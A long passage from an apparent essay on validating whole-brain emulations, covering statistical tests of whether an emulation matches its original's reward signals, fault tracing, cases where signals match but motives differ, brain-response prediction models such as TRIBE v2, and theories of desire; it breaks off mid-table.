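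The repeats also have to come from the person who was emulated. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* estimates a ceiling from how well each participant matches the group average. This method is reasonable for a model of people in general, but it treats whatever is unusual about one person as noise.

### The original or a stranger

An emulation can match the original closely without being a good copy of that person in particular. If the accumbens response in the example has an ICC of 0.15 and one person's sessions vary with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard deviation of typical responses across people is only about 0.08. A margin of 0.10 around an average person's typical response would then include about three-quarters of everybody else.

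Feather and colleagues' standard has the same limitation because it tests whether a model could be a brain, not whose brain it is. They report that artificial networks not built to copy any individual predict some recordings from monkeys' visual cortex about 90% as well as another monkey's brain does. Fitting a model to an individual may not solve this problem. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes "digital twins" of mice that researchers made by training a core model on recordings from eight animals, then customising it to one animal with a little extra training. Much of a twin's accuracy could come from what the mice have in common.

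The simplest solution is to compare the emulation's signals with those of the original and of 19 other people who did the same tasks on the same scanner. If the emulation's signals had nothing specific to the original, the original would be the closest match one time in 20 by chance.

A likelihood ratio uses the data more fully. It is the probability of the results if the emulation copies the original, divided by their probability if it copies a stranger. This is a simple kind of Bayes factor. Pawel and colleagues recommend Bayes factors as an alternative to equivalence testing because they can support either hypothesis or show that the data are inconclusive.

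Take one measure, such as the response to praise divided by the response to money. Let x be the original's score and y the emulation's, both in standard deviations from the population average. Suppose x and y correlate at r when the emulation copies the right person, and at 0 when it copies a stranger. If the scores are normally distributed, the log likelihood ratio is

ln LR = −0.5 ln(1 − r²) + [2rxy − r²(x² + y²)] / [2(1 − r²)]

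With r = 0.4, if the original and the emulation are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, the ratio is about 2 to 1 in favour of the original over a stranger. If the original is 1.5 above average and the emulation is 1.5 below, the ratio is about 4 to 1 against the original. If both are only 0.1 above average, the ratio is 1.09 to 1, because most strangers would also be close to average.

When the emulation does copy the original, the second term averages to zero, so each independent measure adds −0.5 ln(1 − r²) to the expected log likelihood ratio. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0.

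| Correlation r | Expected gain per measure | Measures for expected odds of 20 to 1 | Measures for a 90% chance of at least 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0114 | 264 | About 715 |
| 0.4 | 0.0872 | 35 | About 90 |
| 0.8 | 0.511 | 6 | About 13 |

The last column is included because chance has a large effect on the result. *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors* (Huffmann and Mittelbach, 2021) shows that the total varies symmetrically around its expected value, and that each measure adds r² to its variance. About half of all faithful emulations would therefore fall short of the expected odds. False alarms are rarer, since an emulation of a stranger would reach 20 to 1 in favour of the original at most 5% of the time.

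Nobody is likely to find 264 independent reward measures, so planners need a higher r. For a perfect emulation, r depends only on noise. Comparing one session with one equally noisy run gives an r equal to the ICC, which might be 0.15. Averaging the 12 sealed sessions raises the original's reliability to 0.68, and averaging many runs of the emulation removes its noise. Together, these steps raise r to √0.68, or 0.82, which reduces the expected number of measures needed to six. A real emulation would also have faults, so it would need more measures.

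Planners can also use the baseline to choose measures on which the original is unusual, without looking at the emulation. With r = 0.4, a measure on which the original is two standard deviations from average has an expected gain of 0.327 instead of 0.087, so about 10 such measures would provide as much evidence as 35 chosen without this criterion.

These figures assume normally distributed data and a known population mean and spread. Researchers would have to estimate both from the comparison group, and if that group were younger or healthier than the original, an emulation of any older person might appear to match. The calculation also assumes that strangers' scores are unrelated to the original's. A sibling's might be related, so telling the original from a sibling would take more measures.

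The most serious mistake is to assume that voxels are independent. A scan provides thousands of them, but many respond together. Suppose 35 regions all reflect the same lasting trait, each with r = 0.4, and their daily fluctuations correlate at 0.8 because alertness and head movement affect all of them. Multiplying the 35 likelihood ratios together would give expected odds of 20 to 1. The correct calculation, which uses Huffmann and Mittelbach's formula for correlated measures, gives about 1.1 to 1. If the fluctuations were independent, averaging the regions would cancel some of the noise. Adding a few different tasks will usually help more than adding a few hundred voxels.

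### What to compare first

The best measures to start with are those that errors in the forward model are least likely to affect.

The rank order of items is probably the most robust measure. If the original responds more to the concert ticket than to the coat, that order will stay the same even if the scanner has a different gain or the response levels off at high activity. Items close in value will often swap places by chance, so the party should compare the whole order with the one from the original's own repeat sessions.

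Ratios between responses cancel the gain and can be used to find a learning rate, as in the earlier examples. They become unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so the party should average the responses over trials before dividing.

Timing is harder to use with fMRI because blood vessels delay the signal. Comparing two responses in the same region helps because it cancels whatever delay they share. If the person's accumbens peaks one second later for praise than for money, the emulation's should too. *Equivalence testing for functional data* (2014) extends equivalence tests from single numbers to whole curves, so the party making the comparison could set a margin around the entire time course.

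The party can next compare how much the response changes with hunger or lack of sleep in the person and in the emulation. An error in the signal's resting level would not affect that change, and dividing the change by another response would also remove the effect of the signal's gain.

Raw amplitude should come last. Suppose the original's responses to three items are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6%, and the emulation's are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2%. The correlation is 1, but R², which compares the squared errors with the variation in the original's responses, is −6. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues point out that R², unlike correlation, is affected by differences in scale. The party should report both, because the doubling could be a harmless error in the forward model or a sign that the emulation reacts twice as strongly to everything.

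Researchers also have to decide in advance how many tests the emulation must pass. If a faithful emulation has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten.

### Acceptance tests proposed for emulations

Researchers have proposed broader tests into which a comparison of reward signals could fit. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as the degree of correspondence between the characteristics of the real person and those of the emulation. They propose two groups of tests:

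- Network dynamics: how often neurons fire, the gaps between spikes, correlations between neurons, repeating patterns of spikes, and responses to stimuli.
- Thinking and behaviour: memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding, together with the person's own memories and professional skills.

The emulation should match the original, not score as high as possible. If the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. By the same logic, if the original barely responded to praise, a strong response in the emulation would be a fault. Linssen and Koene want researchers to check that each test gives consistent results and measures what it is meant to. They don't set pass marks, and they regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

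Most of their examples test abilities, but they also note that needs, desires and goals could shift simply because the person no longer has a biological body. They therefore suggest testing soon after the upload, which would help to separate copying errors from the effects of a new life. Some later tests would still be necessary, since a fault in how the emulation learns might take months to change what it wants.

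Both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which set out its own views after Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon had connected an existing model of the fly's brain to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and fed. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that the body already had controllers for these movements. The brain model only had to select one, using a few neurons that Eon had picked by hand. A short script that made the body groom when dusty and feed near sugar would have produced much the same behavior.

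Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a ready-made body can hide a brain model's errors, and that validation has to examine internal activity both during and outside tasks. Its tests include whether the emulation changes between states as the animal does, and whether it carries one individual's memories or synaptic strengths. The foundation considers a model that fails these tests generic rather than an upload. A ready-made body could also hide errors in a human emulation. If its virtual face smiled automatically at good news, the smile would not be evidence of pleasure. The foundation acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a full list of criteria.

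It also runs a challenge that tests reconstruction methods on artificial tissue. Participants receive simulated brain data from a hidden circuit and try to build a working copy. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits*, the most important question is whether the copy performs the hidden circuit's function. The organisers also list the changes needed to correct the copy's wiring, while the accuracy of individual neurons may matter less. One practice circuit has seven neurons and fires only when exactly one of its two inputs does.

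A future round could hide a small reward circuit with a known learning rate, to test whether a method can recover that rate from structure alone. Success would not guarantee that the method works on real tissue, because the organisers admit that some of their assumptions about how neurons encode information are almost certainly wrong.

The standard for success also depends on why someone builds an emulation. Koene (2025) argues in *From Structure to Self* that medical uses require evidence of both cognitive ability and a preserved sense of self, and that the right tests depend partly on assumptions about the mind. The 2008 roadmap includes a looser criterion, "social role-fit emulation", which Muehlhauser (2014) used in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* to set aside questions of consciousness. An emulation might fill a person's role at work well but care about different things than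 that person does at home.

### Tracing a mismatch

Suppose the emulation's synthetic accumbens response to winning money is half the size of the original's. The cause could be a serious fault in the emulation or something as minor as a missed breakfast. Operators should first check explanations that don't require changing the simulated brain, because otherwise they might alter a circuit that was already correct.

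| Possible cause | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| Wrong inputs or bodily state | Correcting the input or state, with the brain model unchanged, restores the response |
| Forward-model error | Another instrument's signals match, or tasks without rewards show the same error in that region |
| Change since the last recording | The emulation fits the latest recordings and bids better than the earlier ones |
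| Wrong neuromodulation | One change to the dopamine system corrects errors in several regions and tasks |
| Wrong circuit | The error remains after the other checks and starts at a particular place in the network |

**Inputs and bodily state.** Operators would compare the session log with the inputs the emulation received and with its simulated bodily state, and ask whether it had believed the money was real. They would then restore the saved state, correct one thing at a time and rerun the session. If feeding the emulation returns the response to normal, the accumbens probably didn't cause the mismatch.

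**The forward model.** The operators would next check whether the original's signal falls within the range the forward model gives for plausible blood-vessel values. If it does, the fMRI data can't show that the neurons are wrong. An error in the strength of the blood response should change all responses in the region by a similar proportion, including those unrelated to reward. If the response to money is half what it should be but the response to pressing a button is correct, the blood vessels are an unlikely cause. Electrode recordings provide a separate check for the few people who have them.

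**A change in the person.** Suppose the original's response to pictures of sailing was 0.6% three years before the scan, 0.5% a year later and 0.4% a year after that. An emulation that responds at 0.3% is well below the average of 0.5%, but it fits the trend. Falling bids for sailing trips would support the explanation that the person had changed, as would stable responses to other items. A sudden change after the last session would be harder to confirm, but if the emulation remembered a frightening accident at sea, relatives could say whether it had happened.

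**Neuromodulation.** A fault in the dopamine system should affect many things at once, such as the response to money, the speed of learning and the effect of methylphenidate. Operators could adjust one general setting, such as how much dopamine each spike releases, and see whether several errors shrink together. An error in a general setting would not normally explain why the emulation ranks a coat above a concert ticket when the original did the opposite. They would need to confirm any repair on recordings that were still sealed.

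Before blaming the wiring for a mismatch, operators should rerun the emulation with shorter time steps. Linssen and Koene note that steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire together artificially, and that this effect gradually disappears as the steps shorten. If the mismatch remains, operators can follow the signal from the senses towards the accumbens and look for the earliest point where it differs from the original's. They would then know which microscope images to check again. Linssen and Koene mention that manual checks of a fly larva's brain map suggested the reconstruction had missed some connections. Feedback between regions would make the search difficult, since a fault in the accumbens can alter activity in the cortex a moment later.

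An emulation could have several of these faults at once. If correcting its hunger closes only half the gap, the operators should keep the correction and continue down the list. Nobody has been able to try this order on a human emulation, but researchers could practise by giving a simulated brain a known fault and asking another team to find it.

### When the signals differ but the choices agree

The emulation might make the same choices as the original even though its signals don't match. The forward model may be at fault rather than the neurons, or the choices may have been too easy. Almost any version of a person who loves sailing would choose a sailing trip over a dental appointment, so the party should concentrate on options that the original found nearly equal. It should also allow for the original's inconsistency. If the original changed their mind on 10% of choices when they repeated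 the task, the emulation should not have to match every choice.

A third possibility is that the difference in signals is real but has not yet affected a choice. Take the two learners from the earlier example, with learning rates of 0.2 for the original and 0.5 for the emulation. After three wins and one missing reward, the original expects 0.390 from the new symbol and the emulation expects 0.438. Both still choose it over a familiar symbol worth 0.3. Their prediction errors have differed since the second win, but a test of choices alone would not have detected this.

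If the new symbol then fails to yield a reward a second time, the original's expectation falls to 0.312 and the emulation's to 0.219. The original stays with the new symbol, and the emulation switches to the familiar one.

The party should therefore report signals and choices separately instead of averaging them into one score. If the person and the emulation still made the same choices when the options were difficult or unfamiliar, and after a long period of learning, a mismatch in their signals would be weak evidence that the person's preferences had changed. It would still be good evidence that the emulation reached those choices differently, provided the operators had ruled out the forward model as the cause of the mismatch.

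## How signals can match when motives differ

An emulation could also fail in the opposite way, by producing the right signals while wanting different things from the original. Suppose the builders never saw the sealed recordings, the forward model was accurate, and the emulation's signals in the ventral striatum and vmPFC matched the original's. The emulation's motives could still differ in ways that those signals would not reveal.

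### The same code for different tastes

People with anorexia nervosa prefer low-fat, low-calorie foods, sometimes to the point of starvation. In *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice*, Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues (2025) compared 30 female patients with 29 healthy women. Each participant rated 60 foods from 0 to 10 and then, in a scanner, made 210 choices between pairs of foods. Afterwards she received a snack based on one choice the researchers picked at random.

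The patients mostly chose low-fat foods and avoided high-fat ones. But their choices matched their own ratings about as consistently as the controls' did, and both groups decided faster when they liked one food much more than the other. A standard model of decision-making, in which a person gathers evidence for each option until one option reaches a threshold, fitted both groups equally well. The patients seemed to value different foods from the controls but to choose between foods in much the same way.

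The researchers then tested whether vmPFC activity rose with the average rating of the two foods on the screen. The estimated slope across the groups was 2.39 (94% interval −0.05 to 4.83), and the estimated difference between the groups was −0.72 (−4.23 to 2.79). Activity therefore appeared to follow each group's own values in a similar way, even though the values themselves differed greatly. If builders had given a healthy woman's emulation a patient's tastes, a comparison of slopes might not have detected the change.

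However, the evidence for a shared code is weak. Muratore and colleagues count an effect as credible only if its interval excludes zero, and the interval for the vmPFC slope narrowly includes it. The interval for the group difference includes differences larger than the slope, so the study can't show that the two groups' signals were equivalent. These estimates pool about 20 hours of food choices from 59 people, so one person's slope from a single 21-minute session would be far less certain.

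Another signal did differ between patients and controls. In patients, but not in controls, striatal activity was more closely linked to decision time when they chose foods than when they judged the colour of moving dots. Comparing more than value signals might therefore show that something had changed, although this result came from the caudate and putamen, not the accumbens, and would not show which foods the patients wanted.

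The best defence is to compare which items get which values, as in the earlier example of the emulation with reversed preferences. Suppose the original's response has a slope of β on their own values, and those values have a correlation of c with someone else's. If both sets of values have the same spread and nothing else about the items affects the response, regressing the response on the other person's values gives a slope of cβ. With a β of 0.1% and a c of −0.5, the slope is −0.05%, which is easy to distinguish from 0.1% if the data are good. With a c of 0.8, the slope is 0.08%, which is much harder to distinguish. A test made up of popular snacks would mostly involve high correlations like this.

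The regression also measured ratings relative to each participant's own average, so if someone came to want every food less by the same amount, their slope would not change.

### Values people refuse to sell

People refuse to trade some commitments for any amount of money. Researchers call these sacred values, whether or not they are religious. If a sacred value is something with a very high subjective value, it should produce an especially strong signal in the vmPFC and striatum, but if it works more like a rule, it might produce hardly any signal there.

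In *The price of your soul* (2012), Berns, Bell and colleagues tested this with 43 people, 32 of them in a scanner. Participants read 124 statements one at a time. The statements formed 62 opposing pairs, on subjects from soft drinks to belief in God and willingness to kill an innocent person. Participants then chose the statement from each pair that applied to them. After the scan, they learned that they could sell any choice by naming a price between $1 and $100 and signing a document that stated the opposite. On average, they offered 59% of their choices for sale, and the researchers treated the choices they refused to sell as sacred.

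Two areas on the left side of the brain were more active when participants first read statements they later refused to sell. One was the temporoparietal junction, which was also more active when participants made choices they later said were based on right and wrong. The other was the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps retrieve rules. The vmPFC and striatum showed no significant difference. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules, without weighing costs and benefits.

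If so, an emulation could match every value signal in the baseline and still name a price for something that the original would never have sold. But there are several reasons to doubt the conclusion:

- The offers were small. Each participant's payment was the average across all the items, so selling one choice for $100 would have added only about $1.61. Some refusals may have meant that the money wasn't worth the bother. Berns and colleagues reply that few people named prices close to $100, which suggests that a higher limit would have made little difference.
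- Signing a document is not the same as acting on it.
- The main comparison averaged the statements people agreed with and the ones they rejected. Imagine that the vmPFC responds at +3 to a sacred statement and −3 to its opposite, but at only +1 and −1 to statements about soft drinks. Both pairs average zero, so this comparison would find no difference, although the response to the sacred pair was three times as strong.

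Later research complicates the idea of a separate system for rules. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* describes brain scans of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona. Their inferior frontal gyrus was less active when they rated their willingness to fight and die for sacred values than for other values. This area makes up much of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which was more active for sacred values in the earlier experiment. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. Both experiments found less activity in parts of the parietal cortex for sacred values, which is consistent with less weighing of drawbacks. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review, warns that samples chosen for their extreme views limit what researchers can conclude about other people.

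The behavioural result is more useful as a baseline. When 28 of the scanned participants repeated their choices 6 to 14 months later, 96.4% of their sacred choices were the same. Nearly everyone would give the same answer to some of these questions, so the figure doesn't show that refusals can identify a person. But refusals seem far more stable than the size of an fMRI response to money.

### Wanting, liking and learning

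The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward, and "wanting" is the pull that makes a person or animal go after it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* also separates "wanting" from learning, because the pull of a cue can change after an animal has learned what it predicts.

In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that a lever's appearance meant an unpleasantly salty squirt into the mouth, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to give the rats a strong need for salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. They had learned nothing new about the lever, but they now wanted the salt it predicted.

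With a cue for food, hunger might act as a simple multiplier:

W = κV

In the equation W = κV, V is the learned value expected after a cue, W is how strongly the cue attracts the person or emulation, and κ depends on the state of the body and dopamine system. Suppose the original and the emulation have both learned that a cue is worth 0.75, but κ is 1 for the original and 0.4 for the emulation. The cue then attracts the original at 0.75 and the emulation at only 0.30. If prediction errors depend on V and not on W, the two will produce identical errors and appear to have the same learning rate. The emulation would have learned as much about the reward as the original but would make much less effort to get it.

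Dopamine experiments support part of this separation. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews evidence that raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, while blocking it has the opposite effect. Neither raising nor blocking dopamine reliably changes the rats' signs of pleasure. An emulation with a faulty dopamine system might therefore enjoy sailing as much as the original did but rarely arrange to go.

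Even a match in "wanting" might not cover everything people ordinarily mean by the word. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and Robinson use quotation marks for urges triggered by cues, which depend heavily on dopamine and the accumbens. Without the quotation marks, wanting means having a goal in mind. A smoker can want to quit while "wanting" a cigarette. If the emulation's accumbens responds to cigarettes as the original's did, the emulation has probably kept the craving, but it may have lost the wish to quit.

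Edmund Rolls disagrees about how separate seeking a reward is from enjoying it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his theory that the same specification of a reward makes an animal work for it and produces the emotion when it arrives, so evolution needs only one specification for both. If Rolls is right, an emulation that valued sailing correctly should both seek it and enjoy it. The dopamine experiments suggest that seeking and enjoyment can separate, at least under drugs or genetic changes. Most of that evidence comes from animals, though, and it is unclear how often an error in an emulation would have a similar effect.

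### One signal from several mental processes

Researchers make a reverse inference when they reason backwards from brain activity to a mental process, such as concluding that a person is valuing something because their vmPFC is active. Russell Poldrack warned in 2006 that these inferences are often weak because most brain regions take part in many processes. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* gives the example of the amygdala, which fearful faces reliably activate. Learning, surprise and attention also activate it, so its activity does not show that someone is afraid.

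*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* uses Bayes' rule to make the argument precise. If A is the activity and C is the mental process, then

P(C | A) = P(A | C) P(C) / [P(A | C) P(C) + P(A | not C) P(not C)]

Suppose vmPFC activity rises in 60% of the cases in which someone is valuing an item and in 30% of the cases in which they aren't, perhaps because they recognise the item or are thinking about themselves. The conclusion then depends heavily on how likely valuation was before anyone looked at the scan:

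| Chance of valuation before the scan | Chance after seeing vmPFC activity |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 89% |

The prior probability depends largely on the task. It would be high when someone is bidding for a sailing trip, but lower when they are looking through family photographs.

The evidence on sacred values has the same problem, because the temporoparietal junction and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex also have several functions. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* makes this criticism of brain-imaging research on moral judgement in general.

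Reverse inference can still work when a region is selective. *When fixing problems kills personal development* argues that rejecting every such inference is too pessimistic, even though some well-known ones have failed. For example, many researchers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict until others showed that effort alone could produce it. Locating activity more precisely may help. *Functional differentiation in the human ventromedial frontal lobe* divides the region into six parts and identifies the mental processes associated with each. If one part responded in 60% of cases with valuation but only 6% of cases without it, seeing activity there would raise the probability of valuation from 50% to 91%.

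An emulation's builders would have copied the original's circuits, so they would have good reason to expect the same mental process before they compared any signals. Suppose they are 90% confident of this, and matching signals are 90% likely if the process is the same and 50% likely if it is different. After a match, their confidence should rise to 94%. If they had started at 50%, it would have risen only to 64%. Most of their confidence in the first case therefore comes from how they built the emulation rather than from the match.

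### Predicting brain signals without copying the brain

A model could also produce the right signals without having any motives. In March 2026, Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* announced a model that it called a "digital twin of human neural activity". *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing AI models turn a video, its sound and its transcript into lists of numbers, and another network learns to predict fMRI signals from those numbers.

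The researchers trained TRIBE v2 on about 450 hours of brain scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. On the dataset where it did best, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response to a film, about twice the correlation between a typical participant's own recording and that average. The researchers can also adapt it to an individual using at most an hour of that person's data.

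Predicting one person's signals is harder. An earlier version of TRIBE won a 2025 competition with an average correlation of 0.215 on films unlike those in its training data. *MIRAGE* (Gocke, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, 2026) has since reached 0.227 on that test and 0.323 on a new season of a sitcom whose other seasons were in its training data. A correlation of 0.227 explains about 5% of the variance, although noise would keep even a perfect model well below 100%.

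A model of brain responses can match experimental results without being organised like a brain. Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, found that TRIBE v2 reproduced the direction of 11 of 14 effects from an experiment in which people looked at charts, where about seven would be expected by chance. But Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, found that its predictions lacked two basic features of the human cortex: neighbouring points in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and the auditory cortex is arranged by pitch.

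TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole image, which explains the missing visual map. The missing map of pitch is more surprising. The model did put responses to motion in the right place. Of the 1% of points that responded most selectively to motion, 22% were in an area that covers only 0.42% of the cortex.

Much simpler models can also do well over short periods. In *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave several models a film and a person's eight most recent brain images. A linear formula generally predicted the next images better than neural networks. When the researchers supplied new recordings at least every four images, the formula did almost as well without the film. Their simulations suggest the slow blood response helps, because it makes each image resemble the last. A close match over a few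 seconds is therefore poor evidence that a model has the right mechanism, especially if the model keeps receiving real recordings, as the Digital Twin Brain did.

Current models would probably fail a test based on reward. TRIBE v2's scores were two to three times lower in regions below the cortex, including the accumbens, and MIRAGE was weaker in the medial prefrontal cortex than in sensory and language areas. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) notes that a version of TRIBE limited to the cortical surface leaves out the ventral striatum, and reports that the predicted signal did not track which parts of videos people replayed.

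TRIBE v2 also has no bodily state. *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (2026) points out that its output depends entirely on the stimulus, so it would give the same response to a cake whether the viewer was hungry or full. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model behaviour.

But someone could add hunger, tiredness and choices to the inputs and train a similar model on the original's reward sessions. It might then match the original's signals in new sessions of the same tasks. Bossard and colleagues note that such models don't directly explain how receptors and circuits generate the activity the models predict. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether these models will help them understand how brains work.

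An emulation built from a wiring map would not be a model of this kind, but the objection becomes more serious if its builders fill gaps in the map with components trained to reproduce brain signals. The more of the reward system those components replace, the weaker a match in reward signals would be as evidence that the original's circuits had survived.

### Rare and distant situations

Some of a person's strongest motives may affect only a few of their decisions. Someone might be willing to risk their life for a sibling but never have to. Most baseline tasks would involve snacks, small sums of money and outcomes that arrive within hours.

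Suppose the emulation and the original agree on all 210 choices in a food task. If the choices are independent, the 95% upper limit on their true rate of disagreement is about 3/210, or 1.4%. That limit applies only to choices like the ones in the task, not to decisions about whether to forgive a parent or report a friend to the police. Muratore and colleagues caution that even real decisions about food usually involve more than two options, such as everything in a kitchen cupboard.

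Short delays can also hide large differences. Imagine that each year of waiting multiplies a reward's value by 0.95 for the original but by 0.80 for the emulation:

| Delay before receiving $50 | Value to the original now | Value to the emulation now |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $49.90 | $49.57 |
| One year | $47.50 | $40.00 |
| 20 years | $17.92 | $0.58 |

A task with a two-week delay would probably not reveal the 33-cent difference. Yet the original would value a benefit 20 years away, such as a young child's future or a pension, about 31 times as much as the emulation would.

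Researchers can ask about rare situations hypothetically, but the answers may not match what people would do. During the scan, Berns and colleagues asked participants whether any sum would persuade them to change their behaviour or beliefs for life. Participants later sold their choices more often than these answers implied. The comparison isn't quite fair, since signing a document to sell a choice is easier than changing a belief. The items few people would give up hypothetically were mostly the ones few people sold, so hypothetical questions may be better for finding the order of someone's commitments than their exact strength.

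For some motives, rare decisions plausibly draw on the same values as common ones, but the evidence on sacred values suggests that this may not hold for all motives. Where it does hold, an emulation that responds normally to a friend's approval, a child's success and a small loss might also respond normally in a crisis, which would support the test.

### Tests to add

Planners could reduce each of these risks by expanding the baseline and the emulation's tests. The item-by-item comparison would check the content of the value code, especially for items where the original has unusual tastes. Comparing how much the original and the emulation bid would also reveal a general loss of interest.

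To test sacred values, researchers could have the volunteer repeat the statement task with personal commitments, such as loyalty to a friend or a promise about a child. They should pay the full price for each choice they buy, rather than an average price, and record which choices the volunteer refuses to sell at any price. They should also add the temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex to the comparison, and analyse accepted and rejected statements separately. If the volunteer refuses to sell something in two sessions a year apart but the emulation readily names a price, researchers should not take a match in the vmPFC as evidence that their motives match.

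Wanting, liking and learning need separate measures. The person and the emulation could squeeze a hand grip to earn a food reward, rate the pleasure of receiving it, and learn which new symbols predict it. Researchers could then make both hungry and show them the symbols again before either eats. If the symbols become more attractive to the person but not to the emulation, the emulation may have kept what the person learned without the link between hunger and wanting.

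The familiar but disliked items already in the baseline would help separate value from familiarity. Researchers could also use decoders trained on many experiments, which *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes as a way to make reverse inference more specific. If a decoder detected both memory and valuation in the original's whole-brain signals but only memory in the emulation's, the match in the vmPFC would be misleading. In the emulation, operators could weaken the simulated memory of the family dog and check whether the value response changed.

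A statistical imitation would make a useful control. The independent party could train a TRIBE-style model on the same sessions that the builders used for fitting, then give the sealed tests to both it and the emulation. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) argues that accuracy on held-out data is necessary but not sufficient for judging such a model. If the imitation scored as well as the emulation, the test would not have shown that copying the circuits mattered.

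The session with methylphenidate would probably be the most revealing comparison, because a model that had only learned the usual patterns would have no examples of the drug's effects. A simulated intervention would not be enough. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, describes a statistical model that can estimate how other visual regions would respond if activity in one region changed. Its estimates reproduced the correlations between regions in real recordings better than a linear model's did, but correlations don't measure what happens when someone actually changes a region's activity.

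To cover rare and distant situations, the baseline could include delays from a week to several decades, choices among many options, and imagined dilemmas involving the person's own family. The emulation would remember the original's past decisions, so testers would need new dilemmas similar to the old ones. They could also run a copy of the emulation for months and ask relatives whether it still made time for the people and projects that had mattered to the original. Berns and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically put volunteers in real situations that test their sacred values. If an emulation can suffer, the same restriction should apply to it.

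## Whether value signals are part of a motive or only evidence of it

How much we can infer from a match in reward signals depends partly on what a desire is. If wanting to sail consists of having the right connection between the thought of sailing and a signal in the reward system, measuring that connection measures the desire itself. If wanting to sail is a tendency to go sailing, the signal is only evidence of the desire, because it usually accompanies that tendency but can occur without it.

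Philosophers have defended both views and several others. They mostly agree about the ordinary case, in which someone who wants to go sailing also books trips, enjoys them, often thinks about them and considers them worthwhile. They disagree about which of these a person could lack and still have the desire.

### Desire as a tendency to act

The most widely held theory of desire is dispositional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) says roughly that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. Because the definition refers to belief, tics don't count as desires. A person who stutters has a tendency to stutter, but does not do whatever they believe would make them stutter. The theory also allows for desires that people never act on because they are asleep or want something else more.

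On this view, a value signal may help cause an action, but it is not part of the desire. A match between the person's signals and the emulation's would still help testers predict what the emulation would do in situations they had not tried. If they could observe its choices in every situation, they would not need the signal.

Critics say the theory counts some dispositions as desires when they are not. In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on but does not seem to want them on. The theory may also exclude some real desires, such as wanting a committee to decide in your favour whatever you do. Its defenders can call these wishes instead. But many of the things people care about most, such as the result of a child's medical test, are beyond their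 control, so a test of an emulation's motives should cover such wishes or desires, whatever they are called.

### The reward theory

Timothy Schroeder proposed a different theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Nomy Arpaly developed it in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that to want something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward. "Reward" has a technical meaning here: something is a reward if it triggers the kind of learning that prediction errors drive. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains the argument and defends a modified version. Its main steps are:

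1. Desires are whatever states cause the actions, feelings and thoughts that people associate with desire. Finding out what those states are is a job for science.
2. In humans, a single system is the common cause of these effects: the dopamine reward system.
3. The output of that system is a learning signal. Pleasure and movement are further effects.
4. A desire for something is therefore a state of the reward system in which representations of that thing drive the learning signal.

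People keep their desires while they are asleep, so a desire can't be the signal itself. Schroeder identifies a desire with the way the system is organised. In someone who wants to sail, a representation of sailing will contribute to a learning signal if it occurs. Pober compares this to a light bulb that stays connected to its switch while the light is off.

Arpaly and Schroeder attribute desires to avoid things to a parallel punishment system. So even if they are right, a baseline of reward signals alone would omit those desires.

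### What would have to match if the reward theory is true

An emulation that kept the connection between sailing and the learning signal would keep the desire to sail, not just a sign of it. Matching the signal alone would not be enough, because different representations can produce the same signal.

Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. He matches his partner's step, the partner smiles, and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain releases a learning signal, it could be because he wants his partner's approval or because he wants to dance well. Suppose he wants approval, but his emulation wants to dance well. With invented numbers, their signals would be:

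| What happens | Juan's signal | Emulation's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth step, partner smiles | 1 | 1 |
| Stumble, partner smiles | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth step, partner frowns | 0 | 1 |

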